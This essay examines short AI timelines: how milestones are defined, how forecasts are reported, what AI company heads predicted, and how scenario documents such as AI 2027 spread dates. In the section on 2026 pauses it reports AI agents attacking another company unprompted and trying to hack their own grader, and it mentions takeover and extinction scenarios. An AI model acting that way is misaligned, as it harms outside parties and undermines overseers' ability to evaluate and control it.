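# Short AI timelines at labs, funders and safety institutes, and what it would cost if they were wrong

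## What is being forecast, and what counts as betting on it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, usually one high enough to transform the whole economy. The forecast dates have moved much closer in recent years. Before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant ten to twenty years, and people with "long timelines" saw no sign of such AI within thirty. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) cites Helen Toner's observation that sceptics are now the ones who say ten to twenty years.

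Many heads of AI companies, the largest funder of AI safety (research and policy meant to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe) and some government bodies now treat such AI as likely, or at least plausible, between 2027 and 2030. They have put money, careers and reputations behind that expectation. They may well be right. Todd (2026) scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly everybody had expected slower progress than occurred. The harm if those dates pass without such AI depends on what each of them forecast and what each has committed, and public argument tends to confuse the two.

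### The milestones

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed test, which any one of three things would meet:

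- AI that could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks making up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of the transition itself.

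An AI could pass while lacking many human abilities.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says most people who encountered this definition imagined far too small a change. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the industrial revolution's effect on them dwarfs those of the Black Death and both world wars. He adds in a footnote that the impact need only be more or less locked in by the forecast date, even if people have not felt it yet, which matters a good deal to anyone who later has to score the forecast. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice.

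Ord's own threshold is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose it because plans whose benefits come after that point will probably go wrong. A reader objected that people would argue for years over whether the threshold had been reached. Ord conceded that it was vague but thought a precise test would be worse for his purpose. If the test were "AI can replace 99% of current fully remote jobs", forecasters would end up arguing over the last 1%, some of which may stay human for reasons of legal responsibility, and those jobs don't matter to a planner. He has a point, but nobody will be able to say clearly whether his forecast came true.

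AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions of it vary even more widely. The Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a small poll of 103 AI researchers in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a much more demanding definition, and its median expert gave 2050 as the arrival date, assuming that AGI arrives this century.

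The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has mostly replaced the term AGI with a series of narrower milestones. The first important one in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. Later milestones are an AI that also makes the company's human researchers obsolete, and then an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is roughly what the group means when it still says AGI.

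A company could have an automated coder while most offices still work as they did before, so the forecast date for an automated coder should be earlier than the one for transformative AI. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, puts his median for the automated coder in mid-2032 and for expert-level AI in January 2035, about two and a half years later.

Forecasts of different events can also share a date. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published a research note titled *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Ord reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also has a median of 2032, but for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work. Lifland's forecast for an automated coder is 2032 too, and a careless reader would take the three as a consensus.

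The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers. Some were asked when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others were asked the same about every *occupation*. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is largely a set of tasks. (The dates in the newest round are 2042 and 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.) Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the occupation question came after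 respondents had considered individual occupations such as truck driver and surgeon. Some respondents may also have pictured adoption despite the instruction.

The format of the task question also affected the answers. Respondents who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of success put it 17 years away. For those who instead gave the chance of success by fixed years, the 50% point was 34 years away.

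Much of the forecasting relies on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the model spends on it. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve of the model's success against human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter figure. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours therefore fails about half of the tasks that take a person four hours.

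To get from horizons to a date, a forecaster has to guess which horizon amounts to an automated coder and whether each doubling comes more easily than the last. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, wonders whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether a hundred-year horizon would be needed. METR found that changing the parameter for the second guess could shift the AI Futures model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. People who agree on how fast test scores will rise can still disagree about timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that some people hold long timelines because they think the tests are a poor proxy for general ability.

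### Median, mode and the chance by a date

A timeline is a probability distribution over dates, and a single year is a crude way to report one. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. The mode is the most likely year. The probability of arrival by a given date is the share of the distribution that falls before it.

For AI, these distributions nearly always have a long right tail, which puts the mode earlier than the median. In Kokotajlo's forecast for expert-level AI, which Ord uses as an example, the mode is 2028, the median is 2030, and the 80% range runs from 2027 to somewhere past 2050. Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by 2028, so he can consistently call it the most likely year and still think arrival by then is unlikely. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists newspapers that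 compared the group's old mode with its new median as if the two were the same kind of number.

Two hypothetical forecasters could both give a 25% chance by the end of 2028, while one has a median of 2032 and the other a median of 2040. A headline comparing their medians would put them eight years apart, but a ministry that wants to know what it must have ready by 2028 would get the same answer from both.

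They diverge from 2029. A puts the next 25 percentage points in the four years from 2029 to 2032, while B spreads them over twelve years, at about two points a year. If a doctoral programme's graduates start work at the end of 2032, the chance that they come too late is 50% under A and about 33% under B. This disagreement is real but much smaller than the medians suggest, and it matters only for slow projects.

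Giving two points on a forecast's probability curve would be more informative than giving one. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends summarizing the researcher surveys this way, with a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A median alone would also hide the wide range in Lifland's forecast for an automated coder, whose 10% and 90% dates are 2027 and 2085.

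Forecasts may also be conditional. The August 2026 forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would not refute them. Some percentages measure something other than the probability of the event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the 23% figure for "rapid" progress by 2030 was the share of panelists that the average expert expected to describe the world that way. The institute reworded it after a critic noticed.

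### Statement, belief, planning assumption and bet

People's stated timelines don't always exactly match their beliefs. One commenter on Ord's essay gives a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, then adds that their all-things-considered view is a bit wider, with a later median. In the stated numbers, the commenter gives other people's opinions less weight than they are due, so that forecasters don't end up copying each other in a circle. This gap is small and well-intentioned, but gaps may be larger among speakers who want to persuade an audience or please investors.

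A forecaster's belief can also differ from the output of their published model. With Lifland's own settings, the AI Futures Project model gave a date of late 2030 for the automated coder. He added a year and a half to allow for mistakes he suspected but couldn't identify, and for possible shortages of training data.

A planning assumption is a date or scenario that an organisation uses to make decisions, whether or not anyone there thinks it is the most likely one. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%, and Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor should plan for an eruption even though it probably won't happen that year.

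A bet, more narrowly, is a commitment of money, staff, reputation or law that is worthwhile mainly if transformative AI arrives soon. The test is what the commitment would be worth if the forecast date passed without transformative AI. Tools for monitoring AI models would still be of some use in 2035, whereas a training programme that closed because its graduates would arrive too late would no longer exist. Ord distinguishes betting from hedging, by which he means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone warrants, since that is when the world is least prepared. He suspects that people who work on AI risk may have slipped from hedging into betting, though he admits that he can't see the whole portfolio of their work.

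Now consider a funder who thinks arrival by 2030 only 20% likely and spends half its money on that case. This looks like a contradiction, or at least like panic. It need not be either, because a budget should follow probability multiplied by leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if that timeline turns out to be the true one. Suppose that extra money brings diminishing returns, in the same way, in both cases. Then an even split is best when

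0.2 × leverage if early = 0.8 × leverage if late,

that is, when a dollar does four times as much good in the early case. If it does only twice as much, and each doubling of spending buys the same additional benefit, the early case should get a third of the money. With equal leverage it should get 20%.

So the argument is about the factor of four. The commenter on Ord's essay thinks early arrival offers more leverage because few people are preparing for it, a world that still resembles this one is easier to plan for, and early arrival is more dangerous. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note, counters that later arrival leaves time for resources to grow and for people to understand the problem better. It adds that researchers who can start today probably do have the most leverage if AI comes very soon, but that funders don't, because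 it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. By that reasoning, the half share is harder for a funder to defend than for a researcher, although 2030 is far enough away that a funder can still make a case for it.

Even then, only part of that half is a bet. The same commenter expects most work aimed at short timelines to stay useful on longer ones. If two thirds of this funder's early-case spending would hold its value after 2030, the bet is the remaining third, or a sixth of the whole budget.

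### What it would mean to be wrong

A forecaster who gave a 25% chance of such AI by 2028 has not made a mistake if it doesn't arrive by then. "Uniformly wrong" means that most of the influential actors committed to the same period and it passed without such AI arriving. Each of them may have had a defensible forecast, but the damage comes from their all making the same commitment at once, and it can take three forms.

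The capability may arrive later than forecast. This is the case people usually have in mind, and it does the most harm to those who gave up long-term work, such as training researchers or building institutions, because they thought there was no time for it.

The capability could also arrive on time while society changes slowly. The past year looks somewhat like this. Todd had forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but by September it had solved 94%. He notes that large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared. Economists expect the lag to persist. In a survey described in Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, they gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, and even in that case expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall only from about 61.9% to 59.3%.

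Insiders differ from the public mainly in expecting more of the technology. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, found that more than half of the company's employees think AI could handle at least four fifths of their current work by 2030. Only 5% of US workers think the same of their own jobs. Yet both groups draw much the same link between AI doing their own job and higher unemployment, so if that link is weaker than they suppose, both will be wrong. People would also disagree about whether a forecast had failed, because under Muehlhauser's footnote a forecaster could say that the transformation was locked in on schedule and the statistics had yet to catch up.

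The third possibility is that AI arrives in a form the plans did not fit. Karnofsky's definition allows for this, since it includes a system that transforms one branch of science without being general. A regime built to test general-purpose models might miss such a system. Delay makes a poor fit more likely. Forethought imagines that if AI arrives in 2027, it will come from one of today's leading American companies, in a world much like the present one. By 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken them, and China may be ahead. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead. A plan that depends on good relations with particular American companies could therefore fail in 2035 even if it was based on the right date.

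None of this makes it safe to assume a late date, since a plan built for 2040 fails just as badly if the AI arrives in 2028. An assessment of how much a field has staked should therefore begin with the record: what company heads predicted and how it turned out, how scenario documents fixed certain years in people's minds, and what funders and governments then did. It should then ask whether these people reached similar dates separately or took them from one another. After that, it can estimate the loss of credibility, money and careers if the dates pass, and look for a plan that would hold up whether AI comes early or late.

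## What the heads of AI companies have predicted, and how it has turned out

The best-known short timelines come from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and, less often, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. They rarely give a probability, and what they forecast often changes from year to year, so anyone scoring their predictions has to check the exact wording.

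### Who said what, and when

Altman has changed the milestone more often than the date. In a late 2024 interview he said that AGI might come in 2025, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Many people read this as a forecast, but VentureBeat (2025) noted that he gave no date. It was also unclear which traditional understanding he meant. VentureBeat gave OpenAI's definition as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", while TIME quoted an older one, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Two weeks later, amid rumours that OpenAI had already built AGI, Altman told fans to lower their expectations (Fortune, 2025).

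By the summer Altman was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". That autumn OpenAI set two narrower targets. The Information highlighted the "very specific prediction" of Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, that AI would do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. In February 2026, at a summit in India, Altman went further and said that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, could be two years away. His latest forecast, from 1 December 2026, would be hard to prove wrong, because it is that expectations of AI will have "totally changed" before the end of 2027 (Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) has the full remark).

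Amodei dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", which he and Anthropic have defined with unusual care. In March 2025 the company sent the White House its advice on AI policy, and listed four properties that such a system would have:

- It would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.
- It could use every interface open to a person doing digital work.
- It could work through complex tasks alone for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when necessary.
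- It could control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic wrote on its website that "we expect" these systems "in late 2026 or early 2027", but in its submission to officials it wrote only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025). The website wording sounds like a median, while the submission gives only the early end of a range. Officials therefore received a softer forecast than the public did, and most people who now score Anthropic's forecast will use the public version.

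Amodei's predicted date has since moved slightly later. In January 2026 he argued that powerful AI could be two years away, Semafor reported. In mid-2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if the scaling laws (the observed tendency of AI to improve as developers use more computing power) hold for "only a year or two longer".

Hassabis, who used to be more cautious than the other company heads, still thought in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years off. By May 2026 he was telling the news site Axios 2029 or 2030, and NDTV reported that date along with his remark that humanity stands in the "foothills of singularity". Later that year he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that AGI was two to three years away and that he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).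 By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

Here are the three men's forecasts as calendar dates.

| | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | AGI, perhaps in 2025 (said in late 2024) | Superintelligence, perhaps by early 2028 (said in February 2026) | Later date, higher bar |
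| Amodei | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 (March 2025) | Powerful AI between mid-2027 and mid-2028 (mid-2026) | About a year later |
| Hassabis | AGI between late 2030 and late 2035 (December 2025) | AGI in 2028 or 2029 (2026) | About two to six years earlier |

Amodei and Hassabis were once years apart and now nearly agree, although only Hassabis moved far.

Musk said in 2024 that AI "smarter than the smartest human" would come "probably next year, within two years", which means by the end of 2026 at the latest. In May 2026 NDTV summarised this as a prediction that AGI would arrive "within the next two years", which moved the deadline to 2028. Some of the sense that AGI is always two years away must come from this sort of reporting, although Musk's own dates have contributed to it too.

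Zuckerberg committed Meta to "building full general intelligence" but attached no date, so there is nothing to score.

### Claims that have come due

In March 2025 Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The first deadline was therefore September 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger that tracks prominent AI predictions, counts this as a miss.

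The prediction was wrong, but how wrong depends on what he meant by "the code". By Anthropic's own count, its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. If he meant his own company, he was at least eight months too early but right about nearly everything else. If he meant all the world's code, he was much further off. Even in mid-2026 he claimed only that AI wrote "most of the code at major AI companies", and most programmers work elsewhere. A bank that took his March 2025 prediction literally and stopped hiring programmers would have regretted it, though anyone who ignored him would have been badly surprised by what happened at Anthropic.

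In January 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger counts this as a miss too, though Altman wrote only that it "may" happen. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports that the median user of coding agents among the company's researchers was still using them only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August that researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Across the research organisation, agents did not log more working time than people until June. If agents had not changed much at OpenAI by the end of 2025, they can hardly have changed the output of companies in general. Altman seems to have been about half a year early for OpenAI,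 and nobody has comparable figures for the rest of the economy.

OpenAI has done better on its target of building an AI research intern. It announced on 6 September 2026, just inside the deadline, that it had reached the target by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

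This is a real success, because OpenAI had publicly committed to a date and could have missed it. But OpenAI also defined the goal, measured the result and announced it. The company disclosed that over half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, and that harder tasks needed more steering. Human interns need steering too, so this doesn't disqualify the claim. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

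It will be harder to judge whether OpenAI has met its target for March 2028. The company describes the target as an automated researcher that can work "under human supervision" to advance AI and its safety, and much of what its agents already do might fit that description. Anyone who plans to hold OpenAI to the date should ask now what test it will use.

Anthropic forecast that powerful AI would arrive about now, at the end of 2026. Judging by the four properties, that seems unlikely to come true in the next few months. AI has come closest on the first, at least in mathematics, where it has solved nearly all of FrontierMath. It has further to go on the third, judging by how often OpenAI's agents need help with tasks that take a person less than a day. Hassabis said in April that AI still lacked continuous learning, dependable memory and consistent reasoning, which all matter to a system meant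 to work alone for weeks. In the autumn, Amodei wrote as though AI had not yet reached the threshold.

Only one of the Ledger's five settled forecasts came true, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Amodei, Altman and Musk account for three of the four misses. The 20% success rate doesn't measure how reliable executives are, because the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme. It is more telling that all three executives expected faster progress than occurred, whereas Todd found that nearly all forecasters had expected slower progress.

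### Doubters within the industry

The industry's confidence dropped sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many people found it only a modest improvement. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted in April that AGI would come within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Goldman also quotes Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, calling AGI "overhyped", and Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term, saying GPT-5 was nowhere near it.

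Some of that criticism was about how far AI still had to go, and it may yet prove correct, but it was a poor guide to the following year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. Executives at two companies describe the same thing, and the results of outside tests are broadly consistent with their accounts.

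Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will not reach human-level intelligence, because predicting text does not teach a machine how the world works. He forecast that human-level AI was a decade away, which the Ledger lists as pending. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding team, also said AGI was about a decade away when he spoke to Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He gave more practical reasons, that agents at the time forgot what they had learned and could not be left to do a real job unsupervised.

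OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that they will go to AGI. OpenAI had just abandoned video generation to concentrate on text models, so he was at least acting on this belief. But LeCun never denied that language models would get better at mathematics and code, where the evidence since then is strongest. His claim was about everything else, and it overlaps considerably with Hassabis's list of missing abilities. LeCun and Hassabis differ mainly over how long those abilities will take to develop.

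### Whether the forecasts are marketing

Many people assume that executives make these predictions because they profit from them, and there is plenty to support this. The companies' valuations would make little sense if AGI were twenty years away. Goldman writes that talk of AGI helped OpenAI raise billions. DT Next's *High-wire act* puts the total at more than $122 billion in about a year and says OpenAI is preparing a share offering. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has filed a confidential draft for its own offering and that xAI has raised $20 billion.

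Forecasting short timelines can also help a company lobby in Washington. In the submission where it forecast powerful AI by 2027, Anthropic also asked the government for tighter controls on chip exports and for 50 gigawatts of new power by the same year. Both would help an American AI company, and both sound more urgent if powerful AI is only two years away. For a similar reason, Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay partly as a "positioning statement".

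Hassabis acknowledged that he had chosen some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take AI more seriously. That motive isn't commercial and may be admirable, but it gives listeners reason to adjust his predicted dates slightly later.

DT Next reports that some OpenAI employees had a private chat, jokingly called "Making Sam's Tweets Reality", where they worked out how to build things Altman had just announced. When the head of a company names a date, it is partly a forecast and partly an order. This probably makes narrow targets such as the research intern more likely to be met, since staff can organise their year around them. It helps much less with AGI, because no one knows what work would be enough to achieve it.

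But critics have used the marketing theory to explain opposite behaviour, which weakens it. People said Altman was raising money when he talked up AGI. After he stopped using the word, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, said he was trying to avoid regulation and that it was "smarter" for companies to discuss AGI privately with investors. Either accusation could be true, but if both more and less talk of AGI count as evidence of salesmanship, we can't learn much about what Altman believes from how much he talks about it.

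As of August 2025, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have restricted Microsoft's access to OpenAI's later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to keep the definition loose enough for the board to make that declaration. Goldman mentions a report that people at the company argued over whether publishing a paper on how to measure AI progress would make the declaration harder. This is decent evidence that commercial interests influenced the definition of AGI, but not that they influenced predictions of when it would arrive.

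Executives also know things that outsiders don't, because they see models months before release and can watch their own staff use them. In the spring of 2026 Brockman said that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models coming this year", and he was right. OpenAI's researchers saw the rise in agent use first-hand from June to August, while the public learned of it in September. When Hassabis cuts his estimate by several years in under a year, he may well be responding to something similar at Google. But nobody outside can check, and the people with the best information also have the largest stake in how others see it.

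The most plausible reading is that the heads of AI companies mostly believe what they say, and that incentives affect which beliefs they voice and how firmly. The two versions of Anthropic's forecast fit this reading fairly well.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies' sacrifices are better evidence of their beliefs than anything they said. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the system that was grading them. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that works by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

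In August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on its new model, Astra, after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in this kind of training fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. This second set of restrictions therefore reduced OpenAI's research much less than the 59.2% fall suggests. To its credit, OpenAI published these figures itself. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and in an essay of 30 November it called this a "real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). It gave no figure for that cost.

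Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same September, called for a slowdown. He had thought one made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to learn much from. He now proposed three steps: outside evaluators would get permanent, employee-like access to each company; companies in democracies would agree to limit the pace of progress; and governments would then seek a global arrangement that included China. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, by far the least demanding, so any slowdown would have to wait for other companies and governments to act.

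Altman agreed and promised to match the evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Donald Trump refused. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found that people read the essay as anything from a stunt before the share offering to a plan that didn't go nearly far enough. He also observed that two American companies now dominate the frontier. Amodei's is one of them, and a slowdown that everyone obeyed would benefit whoever was ahead when it started.

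In November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he asked for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself and said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He also wrote that many of the company's recruits had joined because of a responsible practice it was known for, so caution has commercial benefits too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who is sympathetic but critical, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

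I don't think this evidence supports a particular date for AGI, because a company whose agents have just broken into another company has good reasons to stop and fix things even if it expects AGI in 2045. But the pauses count against the idea that executives privately regard the danger as a sales pitch.

They say much less about when AGI will come. Amodei did make one dated forecast about the danger. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over "the entire internet" with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Readers can check whether AI has that ability, or anything near it, by September 2027.

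If the industry slows down, the larger forecasts will become harder to assess. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", which, added to the forecast he made in mid-2026, would put powerful AI between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If it doesn't arrive in 2027, he could attribute the delay to the slowdown. Outsiders would then need the companies' records of what they held back, and for how long, to tell whether the slowdown had worked or the forecast had been too early.

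## How scenario documents spread particular dates

Company heads usually predict AGI in a sentence or two, while a scenario document tells the arrival of advanced AI as a story, with a date on each event. A forecaster can spread their belief over forty years, but a story has to place an event, such as China stealing the AI, in a particular month. This makes a scenario far easier to retell than a probability distribution, and an official who has read one can describe it to a minister in a short conversation.

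In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland said he and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* as a story because they thought it would feel more real than an abstract argument and give people something definite to disagree with. But every added detail makes the whole story less likely. Lifland recalled giving the AI's particular goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

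Authors can't fix this by choosing the most likely event at every step, because they would leave out every surprise. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely version of any one month is uneventful, but the chance of at least one extraordinary event over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. Lifland thinks his team probably still included too few surprises. The UK government wrote five scenarios rather than rely on one.

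### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI much smarter than people until the company fired him that April, and he had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He therefore had both inside knowledge of the subject and a financial interest in it.

He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing roughly threefold each year, and that better algorithms were adding a similar gain. Multiplied together, these give a tenfold gain every year, or roughly ten-thousandfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and the models of 2027. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for giving a chatbot the tools and memory to work on a computer by itself.

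To turn this into a date, he compared models to schoolchildren. In his view, the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken AI from a preschooler to a clever high-school student. He called it "strikingly plausible" that another jump of the same size would produce a model that could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies could then automate AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which would bring superintelligence by the end of the decade.

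People could measure the growth rates but not the comparison with schoolchildren. GPT-4 knew more than any teenager but failed at things most teenagers can do, so it's hard to say what another jump of the same size would produce. Aschenbrenner also argued that spending on computing could not keep growing so fast into the 2030s. If so, a breakthrough is most likely this decade, and if none comes by then, progress towards one would be much slower.

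Ivanka Trump recommended the essays on X later that year and said they predicted that the world was on course for AGI by 2027. Her summary was firmer than the essays' own phrase, "strikingly plausible". Her post shows that the essays had a reader close to power, but not that they changed any policy.

### The steps to March 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used the same phrase, "strikingly plausible", about superintelligence by the end of the decade. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had been on OpenAI's governance team, where he wrote internal reports on how a race to AGI might go. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

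Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting contest run by the research organisation RAND. Thomas Larsen had founded a lobby group, the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland thinks this probably contributed a lot to their success. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, also lists Jonas Vollmer as a team member. Vollmer's venture firm invested early in Anthropic.

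The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By March 2027 it has a superhuman coder, by August an AI better than any human at AI research, and by December a superintelligence. In one ending the company keeps racing and its AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other the company slows down and people survive. The authors worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were, but they still put a single year in the title.

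*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside the story, gives the reasoning for the first date. It counts an AI as a superhuman coder if the company could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has human engineers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as its best engineer.

Their simpler model extended METR's time-horizon trend. In March 2025 the best model could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and they estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the task length a superhuman coder would have to handle was ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that doublings would slow down.

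The effect of these two guesses is easy to work out, assuming a 2,000-hour working year and ignoring the model's other adjustments.

| Task length needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| A month and a half | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| Ten years | April 2031 | April 2028 |

In the right-hand column, the doubling time shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. Any task length, even a million years, therefore comes within reach by the end of 2028.

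All four dates are later than March 2027. Much of the remaining gap closed because the model assumed that AI would speed up AI research well before it could do all the coding. With that speedup included, both forecasters' medians were 2027. A second model started from a test of AI research tasks, which the forecasters expected AI to master in about 2026, and added the time needed to get from there to real work on large and messy projects. It gave 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

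AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* estimates the time from the coder to superintelligence by taking how long each step would take human researchers and shortening it according to how much AI would help. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, 4 times as fast in March 2027 and about 50 times as fast by September, when the company makes a year's progress every week. The authors thought it plausible that events in 2027 would happen up to five times more slowly, which would put superintelligence at the end of 2031.

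### Whether the precision was real

Critics objected that the authors had presented guesses as calculations. This is partly true, and the authors acknowledged it in December 2025 by adding a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there isn't enough evidence to do without it.

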